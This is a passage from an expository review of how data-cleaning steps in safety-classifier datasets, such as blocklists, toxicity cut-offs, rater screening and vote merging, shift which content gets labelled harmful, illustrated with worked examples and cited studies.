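# How Quality Filters in Safety Data Change What Counts as Harm

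## What a harm label records and how a filter can change it

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that marks text as harmful or harmless. Social media companies use these models to find posts that break their rules. AI companies use them, often under the name "guard models", to screen what people type to a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. People or other models label thousands of examples, and the classifier learns to predict those labels rather than applying a handwritten definition of "harmful".

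Raters, whom many papers call annotators, are the people who label items. They get tired, misread instructions and disagree with one another, so dataset builders clean up the data before training. Builders filter the source text, test the raters, merge the votes, throw out disputed items and correct labels that look wrong. A quality filter is any step that removes or changes text, raters, votes or labels in order to improve a dataset. Builders have good reasons for all of these steps, but a quality filter can also move the line between harmful and harmless without any change to the written rules, so someone who reads only the rules will not see that the line has moved.

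### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Labeling begins with a written policy that tells raters or models what to label as harmful. Some policies are a sentence long. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, mention a much longer one, the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used and that a whistleblower shared in March 2021. They ask dataset builders to decide early whether they want each rater's own opinion, which yields a survey of beliefs, or want every rater to apply one rule, which yields the data a company needs to train a model on its content policy. They argue that builders who don't choose end up with labels that serve neither purpose.

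Safety datasets are mostly designed to have labelers apply a single rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen images, gives its human testers the full policy and the instruction "do not apply your personal preference or a generic safety rule". If an image is ambiguous, the testers choose the best answer under the policy text and briefly note the ambiguity, but the true-or-false answer doesn't show it.

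Once they have a policy, builders gather items (posts, prompts, chatbot replies) for raters to label. Each rater's label is a vote, and the builders turn the votes into one final label. Practice varies a good deal. For *TWGuard* (2026), a guard model adapted to local language use, the builders first scored candidate texts with two commercial moderation tools and used the scores to select which texts to label. At least two raters then judged each selected text and settled disagreements by discussion. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stable team of 20 to 30 raters who trained on the harm categories, completed trial labelling and passed an exam before their work counted. Auditors sampled their new labels every day.

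The classifier then learns to predict the final label from the text. Its training data doesn't include the raters' reasons, the discussions that settled disputes, or the posts that someone dropped earlier. Some newer guard models also take the policy as input, but their training examples still carry labels assigned by a person or a model.

"The definition of harm" can mean either the written policy or the effective harm concept, which is the set of cases that the finished labels, or a classifier trained on them, mark as harmful. Suppose a policy prohibits "offensive language" but does not specify whether a teacher may quote it. The effective harm concept includes such quotations if the raters flag them and excludes them if the raters let them pass, even though the policy is the same.

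A label also records a narrower judgment than it seems to. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of WildGuard, a moderation dataset that records whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused. When the auditors reduced these three decisions to a single verdict of safe or unsafe, many items switched from one to the other. Many of these labels looked like mistakes only because someone had read them as answers to a different question. For instance, an assistant can refuse in its first sentence and then give the dangerous help anyway, so "refused" and "harmful" are both correct. Other items switched because WildGuard's categories and thresholds differ from those the auditors applied.

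### The quality steps in order

A dataset builder meets the filters in roughly this sequence, though few projects use all of them.

1. The builder filters the source text, by keyword or by score, to decide what raters will see.
2. The builder chooses raters and removes those who seem careless or unreliable.
3. A rule such as majority vote merges several raters' votes into one label.
4. The builder drops contested items, meaning those to which competent raters give different labels.
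5. Software looks for labels that seem wrong and corrects or deletes them.
6. A large language model assigns labels in place of people, or checks the labels that people gave.

### A thousand posts and five raters

An invented dataset of 1,000 posts, each labeled by five raters, makes the effect of each step easier to follow. The written policy prohibits insults aimed at a group of people but contains nothing about coded insults, in which an innocent-looking word stands in for a slur.

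| Kind of post | Number | Raters A and B | Raters C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 100 | harmful | harmful |
| Coded insults | 200 | harmful | harmless |
| Everything else | 700 | harmless | harmless |

Raters A and B use a concept of harm that covers 300 of the 1,000 posts, so for them the prevalence of harm, the share of items labelled harmful, is 30%. C, D and E use a narrower concept that covers 100 posts, or 10%. All five can cite the policy in their support, A and B because a coded insult is still an insult, and the others because the policy never mentions codes. At this stage the dataset has no final labels, only 5,000 votes, of which 900 are for "harmful".

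How well do these raters agree? Take A from one side and C from the other. They give the same label to the 100 open insults and the 700 ordinary posts, so their observed agreement is 800 out of 1,000, or 0.80. That number flatters them. Most posts are harmless, and two people who handed out labels at random, each at their usual rate, would often agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

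kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. Both would say "harmful" by chance with probability 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and both would say "harmless" with probability 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, for a total of 0.66. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.41. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value suggests systematic disagreement. Researchers describe ranges in between with words such as "fair" or "moderate", but they do not all accept the same thresholds.

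Kappa depends heavily on prevalence. If A and C had each flagged half of the posts and still agreed on 80% of them, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives a more extreme example. One rater correctly finds the single hateful post in a batch of 100, and the other marks all 100 as not hateful. They agree on 99% of the posts, but chance agreement is also 0.99 because the second rater never uses the hateful label, so kappa is 0. A filter that changes how common harm is in a dataset will therefore tend to change kappa even if no rater changes a label.

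Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and can be calculated even when some raters skip items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement, averaged over pairs of votes on the same item, to the disagreement expected if the votes were paired at random. For the five raters here, alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.295, or about 0.59.

Neither number shows the reason for the disagreement. Kappa between A and C would be 0.41 for any 200 posts that A flagged and C did not, whether those posts contained coded insults or someone had clicked the wrong label.

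### Why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement over safety labels: failures in carrying out the task, ambiguity in the policy, and real differences in values. Much of its evidence comes from DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Each source of disagreement needs its own fix. A builder can train raters better to reduce task failures, rewrite the policy to reduce ambiguity, or decide openly whose view should prevail when values differ.

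A label error is a label that the rater would withdraw after a careful second look. For example, the DICES raters had to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the reply was fine. A rater who had misread the task in this way would presumably change the label after rereading the instructions.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how common such errors are in a language task, not a safety one. Four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote a short explanation for every label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations again, including their own, with names removed, and said whether each one made sense. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 label-and-explanation pairs, about 89%. Removing the rest raised alpha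 from 0.35 to 0.50, so the errors were worth removing, but a great deal of disagreement remained. The researchers had chosen items that earlier raters had disputed, so more disagreement remained than would in an ordinary dataset.

When a policy is unclear, even attentive raters disagree. In several DICES conversations, the chatbot changes the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark. Experts labeled these responses safe, but some raters labeled them unsafe because they thought that moving on without comment amounted to accepting what the user said. The policy does not settle which label is correct.

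An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much disagreement a fuller policy can remove. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feeling, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Raters in the first two groups disagreed among themselves about much the same posts, so the short definition seems to have left people to rely on their own views. The 0.78 shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but it is little evidence of whether they think the rule is right.

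Models also disagree about labels when a policy lacks detail. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a safety dataset without detailed guidelines, pairs of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of items.

The third source of disagreement is differing values, which better instructions may not resolve. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists with similar training used the same rubric to score 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rubric's factors, below 0.40, a common minimum. On one factor, agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). The psychiatrists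 disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where one would most want a reliable label. In interviews, each gave a coherent account of good practice, but one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. The results show that expertise and a shared rubric do not guarantee a shared concept of harm, though three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists.

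The line between an unclear policy and differing values is blurry, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. In the example of the 1,000 posts, a builder could end the dispute by adding a sentence on coded insults to the policy. But to write that sentence, the builder would have to side with A and B or with C, D and E, which means choosing what should count as harm.

### What one disputed vote cannot show

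Suppose B marks a coded insult harmful and C marks it harmless. C may have read too fast and missed the code, seen it but concluded that the policy covers only open insults, or thought that coded insults do too little damage to deserve removal. In all three cases, the record contains one vote for harmful and one for harmless.

Asking C again would help, but only partly. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), bilingual raters labeled 96 texts for hatefulness, then labeled them again at least two weeks later. The 22 raters who passed every attention check repeated their earlier label only 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49 between their first and second labels. Half of the texts were in the other language the second time, but this does not explain the result, since raters were slightly less consistent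 on the texts that stayed in the same language. A person who gives a different answer the second time may have corrected an error, be unsure about a hard case, or have changed their mind. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists changing beliefs among the reasons one rater can label the same comment differently over time.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a grid for inferring why raters disagree from their repeated votes. If raters disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, the item probably divides opinion. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To test the grid, two trained researchers sorted items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. On the items about offensive language, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.26, and their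 categories did not predict how consistent the original raters had been. The test was small, with 16 raters and 50 items per task. Even so, if two specialists with the instructions and the text in front of them cannot agree on why people disagree, a builder has little basis for explaining a single stray vote.

Zhang and colleagues offer a test that is, in principle, more workable. They call a disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it doesn't. Applying the test costs money because someone has to supply the context and collect the votes again.

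With many votes, statistics can partly separate raters' random slips from real disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how inconsistent raters were with themselves, separated that noise from each rater's stable opinion, and compared classifiers with the stable opinions instead of the merged label. On a task of detecting toxic comments, the classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier can apparently match the merged labels closely and still conflict with the settled views of many of the people who supplied them. In the invented dataset, A and B flag the same 200 posts, which rules out random slips but not a shared misreading of the policy.

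Most quality filters work without any of this information. A filter will delete real differences in judgment if it treats every disagreement as an error, but it will keep mistakes if it assumes that annotators disagree only because their values differ.

### Two ways a filter acts

A filter can change the labels of items that stay in the dataset, or it can change which items stay. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of both cases for data about groups of people, and the algebra also applies to kinds of text.

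Begin with changed labels. Let p be the share of some kind of post that carries the label "harmful". If a filter turns a fraction u of the harmful labels into harmless ones, and a fraction v of the harmless labels into harmful ones, the new share is

p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v

Suppose 40 of 100 such posts are labeled harmful and a correction step reverses half of those labels. The share labeled harmful falls from 40% to 20%. The dataset still contains the same 100 texts, so checking its size or topics would not reveal the change.

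*PolyGuard* (2025) presents a moderation tool for 17 languages. Two models assigned harm categories to English examples, and a third, larger model decided where they conflicted. The third model tended to flag doubtful cases, which made harm categories more frequent in the final labels. A different tie-breaker could have produced a narrower concept of harm from the same texts.

The removal of items works differently. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, describe a learner that never sees the full distribution of examples, only the distribution among examples that someone kept. For a safety classifier this means that training estimates P(label | text, item kept) and not P(label | text). Bayes' rule connects the two:

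P(harmful | text, kept) = P(harmful | text) × P(kept | text, harmful) / P(kept | text)

If a filter keeps all 60 harmless posts from the same 100 but only 20 of the 40 labeled harmful, the harmful share falls from 40% to 25%. A classifier trained on the remaining posts learns to give posts of this kind a lower probability of harm than the original labels supported, even though no label has changed.

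If the filter's decision depends only on the text and has no further connection with the label, the two keeping probabilities in the formula are equal and cancel out. The classifier then trains on a different mix of texts, but the proportion of harmful labels for each kind of text stays the same. Many filters depend on the votes instead. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, keeps an item only if at least four models agree on whether it is safe. A filter can also act on the policies themselves. *DynaGuard* (2025) trains a guard model on policies that users can define. Its builders removed ambiguous policies and adjusted their labelling prompt over four rounds, until people agreed with 90% of the labels in a small sample from the remaining policies.

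Cortes and colleagues show that a builder can undo the effect of removal by giving extra weight to the remaining items of the kinds that the filter tended to drop. To set these weights, the builder needs to know each item's chance of being kept, which is hard to estimate when it depends on the label. Every kind of item must also have had some chance of being kept. If a filter removes all posts of one kind, none are left to weight, and the classifier will treat such posts like whichever remaining examples they resemble.

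## Filtering the source text before labelling

Builders collect far more web text than people could read, so before any rater sees it, they use software to remove pages that look obscene, hateful or badly written. This filtering can happen twice when developers build a safety classifier. Many guard models start as general language models, whose developers filter the corpus for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later, whoever builds the labelled dataset may also filter the candidate texts, as the makers of TWGuard did with moderation scores, or use scores to select hard prompts for people to label. Researchers have measured the effects of filtering mainly in pretraining corpora, some of which are public.

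### Word lists and score cut-offs

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or web addresses. Software removes every document that contains a listed word or comes from a listed site. Builders often borrow these lists. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the word list behind C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages, was originally used to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a corpus whose builders took about 3.7 million adult addresses from a collection that schools use to control internet access, and so also adopted the schools' idea of what is unsuitable. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that combines a list of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address.

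With a score cut-off, a classifier scores each document and the builder removes everything above a chosen value. A common choice is Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. It was trained on raters' labels of forum comments, and its documentation suggests cut-offs anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied the tool to C4. A cut-off of 0.95 removed 2.3% of the data and a cut-off of 0.3 removed 39%, but a builder could truthfully report having "removed toxic text" in either case.

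Quality filters also use scores, but they start from text the builder wants to keep. A classifier learns to recognise pages that resemble Wikipedia, books or another trusted source, and the builder discards pages that don't.

Toxicity filters at least partly do what their users want. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on the filtered versions of C4 and prompted them to continue text. On a combined measure of toxic output, the model trained with the 0.3 cut-off scored 52% lower than the one trained on all the text, and the model trained with the C4 word list scored 26% lower.

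### Why harmless text about some groups disappears

A word list matches words regardless of context. A news report on a hate crime, a page of sexual-health advice and a joke between friends who have reclaimed a slur may all contain listed words. The 200 coded insults in the earlier example of 1,000 posts contain no listed words, so a word list would let them all through.

A toxicity score can take in more context, but it reproduces the faults of its labels. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe two in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Raters who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Abuse also often targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

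Take an invented corpus of 100,000 harmless documents, of which 5,000 mention a minority group. A filter wrongly removes 10% of those 5,000 documents and 2% of the other 95,000. That leaves 4,500 documents about the group and 93,100 others. In general, if a group's share is s and the filter's error rates are a for the group and b for everyone else, the new share is

s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

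which here is 4,500 out of 97,600. The group's share falls from 5.0% to 4.6%.

The 500 missing documents are a tenth of the corpus, but not a random tenth. Suppose that 600 of the original 5,000 quoted or reclaimed a particular slur, and that all 500 removed documents were among them. The filter has then removed five-sixths of the harmless uses of the word. Now suppose the builder adds 400 hateful posts containing the same slur, which come from user reports and so bypass the filter. Without the filter, 400 of the 1,000 texts with the slur would have been hateful, or 40%. With it, the figure is 400 out of 500, or 80%. A classifier trained on this corpus has few examples of a victim repeating what someone shouted, or of a person using the word about themselves. Even if the raters labelled every remaining text correctly, treating the slur as proof of harm would usually match the labels.

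### The C4 word list and later findings

Dodge and colleagues did the first thorough audit of such a filter by comparing C4 with a version built without the word list. The list removed about 8% of the documents, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, reducing it from 198 billion words and word-pieces to 156 billion. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. One listed word is enough to remove a document, and a long document has more chances to contain one.

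When the team sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove text mentioning sexual orientations than text mentioning any other identity the team searched for. The team checked by hand a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage.

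The audit's best-known findings are about dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on tweets to sort the documents by the variety of English they most resembled. The word list had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. They recommended that dataset builders stop using blocklists on web text.

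In the same year, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different kind of safety measure. They applied several methods for making output less toxic to GPT-2, an early language model, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities. As the team increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African American English went from about three times higher than on White-aligned English to almost 400 times higher at the strongest setting. The experiment tested text generation, and most of its methods don't change the pretraining corpus. It is still relevant to filtering because the team traced the damage to biased toxicity labels, and classifiers trained on such labels also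 set the scores for cut-off filters.

Later work has broadly confirmed the finding on dialect but weakened confidence in the exact figures. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same dialect model on 12 corpora. By their count, the C4 word list cut the number of documents in African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

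But Deas and colleagues then asked three native speakers to read a sample of the texts that the dialect model had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the model was only just confident, and in 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of musicians. The 42% and 37% losses are therefore among texts that a model associates with African American English, many of which are not in the dialect. The direction of the effect has better support than its size, since a separate detector of grammatical features also found every feature less often after filtering.

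Toxicity filters may not be the main cause of such losses. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, measured how well a small language model predicted sentences containing each slang term. It compared the results with the scores those sentences received from the filters for Dolma, the model's training corpus. Toxicity scores had no significant relation to how well the model predicted the sentences, but quality scores did. The model was worse at predicting terms that tended to appear in "low-quality" sentences. This is a correlation across terms, and sentences with low quality scores might be harder to predict for other reasons. Still, a builder who checks only the toxicity filter for bias could miss a quality filter that does more damage.

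### Seven filters on the same web pages

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) provides the broadest comparison so far. It begins with a survey of 55 technical reports on language models and their data, most of them chosen from six public leaderboards, and sorts the methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining into eight strategies. In three of these, developers select which text to include. They use only established sources such as Wikipedia, start from pages that people have recommended, or involve people directly, for instance by asking language communities which sites to include. In four others, developers remove text by word list, web address, toxicity score or quality score. In the eighth, developers state only that they filtered according to their own safety policy.

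Reports on ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filtering strategy. Stranisci and Hardmeier see a decline in openness. Outsiders can download and compare the filtered and unfiltered versions of C4, but newer reports tend to describe filters only in general terms, without publishing the code or the results.

The researchers drew five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software found people's names in the text and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, that records gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions, which the researchers divided into four groups. They use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities such as African Americans. They ran seven filters on the samples and measured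 the share of mentions that each removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, cut-off 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
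| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most, but only three of the five filters clearly support this. HateBase affected post-colonial men slightly more than Western women, and with Perspective API, Western women differed from the other groups by only about four mentions per sample. The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more than women.

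The filters differed in what they flagged as harmful, but the experiment can't directly show how much of the removed text was harmful, because nobody labelled the sentences by hand. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check caught 90% of what Perspective API flagged but only 36% of what FastText flagged. The C4 list mostly matched sexual words, and HateBase mostly matched terms connected with race and gender, along with harmless phrases such as "married to". The most frequent match from the C4 list was "dick", which is also a man's first name. Because the sentences were chosen for naming people, some of these matches may be names.

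The quality filters were poor safety filters because they kept a larger share of the sentences that the other filters had flagged than of sentences overall. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. The one modelled on OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended on Reddit, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

Some of the imbalance between men and women probably reflects what the filters were meant to catch. Among Western women, the word lists and classifiers most often removed text about pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A builder may want that text gone, but removing it still changes which women the corpus describes. The next most affected occupations were actor and film director.

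The researchers acknowledge that their database contains more men than women and more Westerners than others, which may affect how well the software matched names. They also counted only named individuals, so they missed sentences about "Muslims" or "my girlfriend", which probably matter more for a safety classifier than mentions of film stars. They did not train any models on the filtered text and left the effect on a model's behaviour to future work.

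### From a filtered corpus to a trained classifier

All this evidence about C4, dialects and named people describes what a corpus contains. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such a corpus to do badly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any models to test this.

Longpre and colleagues come closest to testing the effect on a safety classifier. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, then trained each further on the same labelled examples to recognise toxic text. Average performance on four test sets was 5.2% lower with the 0.3 toxicity cut-off and 1.8% lower with the word list than with all of C4. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 75.6, was on one of the test sets that people had written to fool a classifier. An inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents, improved average performance by 1.4%.

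The filtered models must have done worse because of the kind of text removed as well as the amount. The 0.3 cut-off removed 39% of the data, but the strictest quality filter removed 54%, and the resulting model recognised toxicity 1.8% better than its unfiltered counterpart.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean C4 text fixed and added text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, up to a quarter of the corpus. The more they added, the better the models detected toxicity. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations also separated toxic from harmless text slightly more accurately. Without intervention, the models produced more toxic text, but the researchers could suppress it more effectively afterwards. As a compromise for models that will serve as moderators, *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk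 Data* (2025) proposes keeping toxic documents in training but teaching the model to understand them without learning to write them.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that removing toxic text from pretraining makes a later classifier less accurate overall. But the results are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show which groups the errors affect, or whether the classifier misses more hate speech, flags more harmless posts, or both. Testing whether a filter changes the effective harm concept for a particular group would require pretraining two models, one with the filter and one without, training both as guard models on identical labels, and comparing how often each flags harmless text by or about that group. None of these teams did this, and none filtered the pool of texts for labelling, where the invented example suggests the effect could be more direct.

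### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Some newer filters target something much narrower than "toxic" or "low-quality" text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a safer stand-in for the most dangerous facts.

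The filter has up to two stages. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target topics, and the team reduced these to a list of 6,178. Any document with at least two of the listed terms counts as suspect. The stricter version of the filter removes every suspect document. In the looser version, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents determines which suspect documents from the final part of training to remove.

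Compared with models trained on the unfiltered text, models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on the filtered text did much worse on the weapons-related questions and about as well on unrelated ones. They were also resistant to 10,000 further training steps meant to teach them the missing knowledge.

A narrow target makes some things easier to check. O'Brien and colleagues had papers that experts had already sorted into target and non-target, so they could calculate error rates. On a test set that also included ordinary web pages, with labels from a language model, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. No comparable figures exist for the C4 word list, because there is no agreed set of "offensive" pages to test it against. The team could also test the finished model with questions about the target material.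 If it can't answer them, the filter has worked, even if people disagree about the borderline documents.

Even so, the filter removed a lot of harmless text. The strict version discarded 8.4% of pretraining documents, roughly the same share as the C4 word list. When the team added the classifier in the final part of training, it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Random samples of what it still removed include a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The errors are uneven here too, but they depend on subject matter, affecting ordinary text about medicine and biology and news about epidemics.

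The measurements also depend on WMDP-Bio being a good definition of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that they adopted the benchmark and did not try to settle where acceptable biology ends. The word list, the classifier's main training examples and the exam all come from the same source, so the high catch rate shows that the filter matches WMDP-Bio's definition. Someone with a different view of the danger would need a new test. The exam also had flaws. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three language models correctly answered 32% of the questions from the answer options alone. The team removed those questions from its stricter test.

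Builders probably couldn't use the same approach for hate speech. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but less well for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without any specific knowledge. Judgments about toxicity also can't be checked against a set of correct answers. Experts can look up the correct answer to a question about virus mutations, but in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters given only a short definition of hate speech barely agreed with one another.

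The study did not test how a narrow filter affects guard models. A guard model that has read little virology might struggle to tell a student's question about vaccines from a request for help with a weapon. However, the filtered models could still answer biology questions when given the relevant passage, so a guard model that receives a detailed written policy with each question might still be able to tell the two apart.

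## Choosing raters and removing unreliable ones

Once a builder has filtered the source text, people have to label it. Builders often hire raters through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, set conditions on who can apply, and later discard the work of anyone who seems careless. These choices determine whose idea of harm goes into the dataset, even though they don't change the text or the written policy.

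### Evidence of careless work

Builders have good reason to screen raters, since people paid by the task can earn more by rushing. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets whose makers had kept the rejected raters' answers. The makers had rejected 19 of 123 raters (15%) in one and 40 of 207 (19%) in the other. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, reports removing more than 350 raters who failed several checks.

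Some careless work is easy to spot. In *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shopping, one rater chose the same option, out of four, on 5,540 of 7,644 questions. It is harder to tell when raters have a language model do the task for them, as they now can. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, told participants not to use AI and flagged those who copied the text of a post. Its screening stage flagged 38% of the people who started.

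Leaving such raters in distorts the share of votes each post gets for "harmful". Suppose that 15% of raters never read the posts. If they click at random, an open insult that every honest rater calls harmful gets only 92.5% of its votes for "harmful", and an ordinary post that every honest rater calls harmless gets 7.5%. If they always click "harmless", the insult gets 85% and the ordinary post gets none. Random clicking moves the shares toward 50%, while always giving the same answer moves them toward that answer.

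### The usual checks

| Check | Bad work it catches | Honest rater it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions, whose answers the builder already knows | Guessing, or misunderstanding the task | Someone who disagrees with the builder's answer |
| Attention checks, with an explicit instruction or an obvious answer | Not reading | Someone who slips once, or who doesn't find the answer obvious |
| Minimum time | Clicking through | A fast or experienced reader |
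| Limit on repeated answers | Pressing one button throughout | Someone with a very lenient or very strict view |
| Agreement with other raters | Random clicking | Someone with a minority view |
| Consistency with oneself | Random clicking | Someone who is torn over hard cases |

Gold questions are safest when the answer is beyond dispute. *EgoNormia* (2025), a dataset about social norms, tested candidates partly on whether they could identify the best action in a scene, and 33% of 350 passed. Some of those who failed presumably misread the instructions, but others may have had a different idea of good behaviour.

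An attention check can avoid this problem by telling raters exactly what to do. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a dataset of dialogues about violence against women and girls, the check quoted a sentence and told raters to tick the box beside it, which they could do whatever their views on violence. But passing shows little about how carefully someone reads the rest. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) re-examines a survey that gave each respondent four attention checks, and finds that passing one correlated only modestly with passing another.

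Builders therefore combine checks, and a rater who passes one can fail another. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, raters decided whether each comment portrayed immigrants negatively. One candidate passed the attention checks but was dropped for agreeing too little with the other raters on this question (average kappa 0.13). The candidate may have misunderstood the question or may have had a different threshold for "negative". The six remaining raters still split four to two on some comments.

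A builder can also test how much a doubtful exclusion changes the results before making it permanent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) required raters to have a 95% approval rate from earlier jobs and removed duplicate responses. However, it kept people who had answered "yes" to all 20 texts or "no" to all 20, then repeated the main analyses without them.

### DIVE and its screening process

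In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in detail the screening for DIVE, a dataset about the safety of AI-generated images. Each of its 1,000 items pairs a prompt with the image a model made from it. The items come from a public challenge in which people tried to get harmful images from innocent-looking prompts. The team favoured items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

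Rastogi and colleagues wanted a range of opinions, so they used Prolific to recruit 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age band and ethnic group (two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups). All had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak fluent English, have at least a technical or community college education, hold an approval rate of 95 or above, and have opted in to studies with harmful content. These requirements narrowed the pool, even though it was balanced by gender, age and ethnicity. In particular, they excluded people who avoid upsetting studies and who might have found more of the images harmful.

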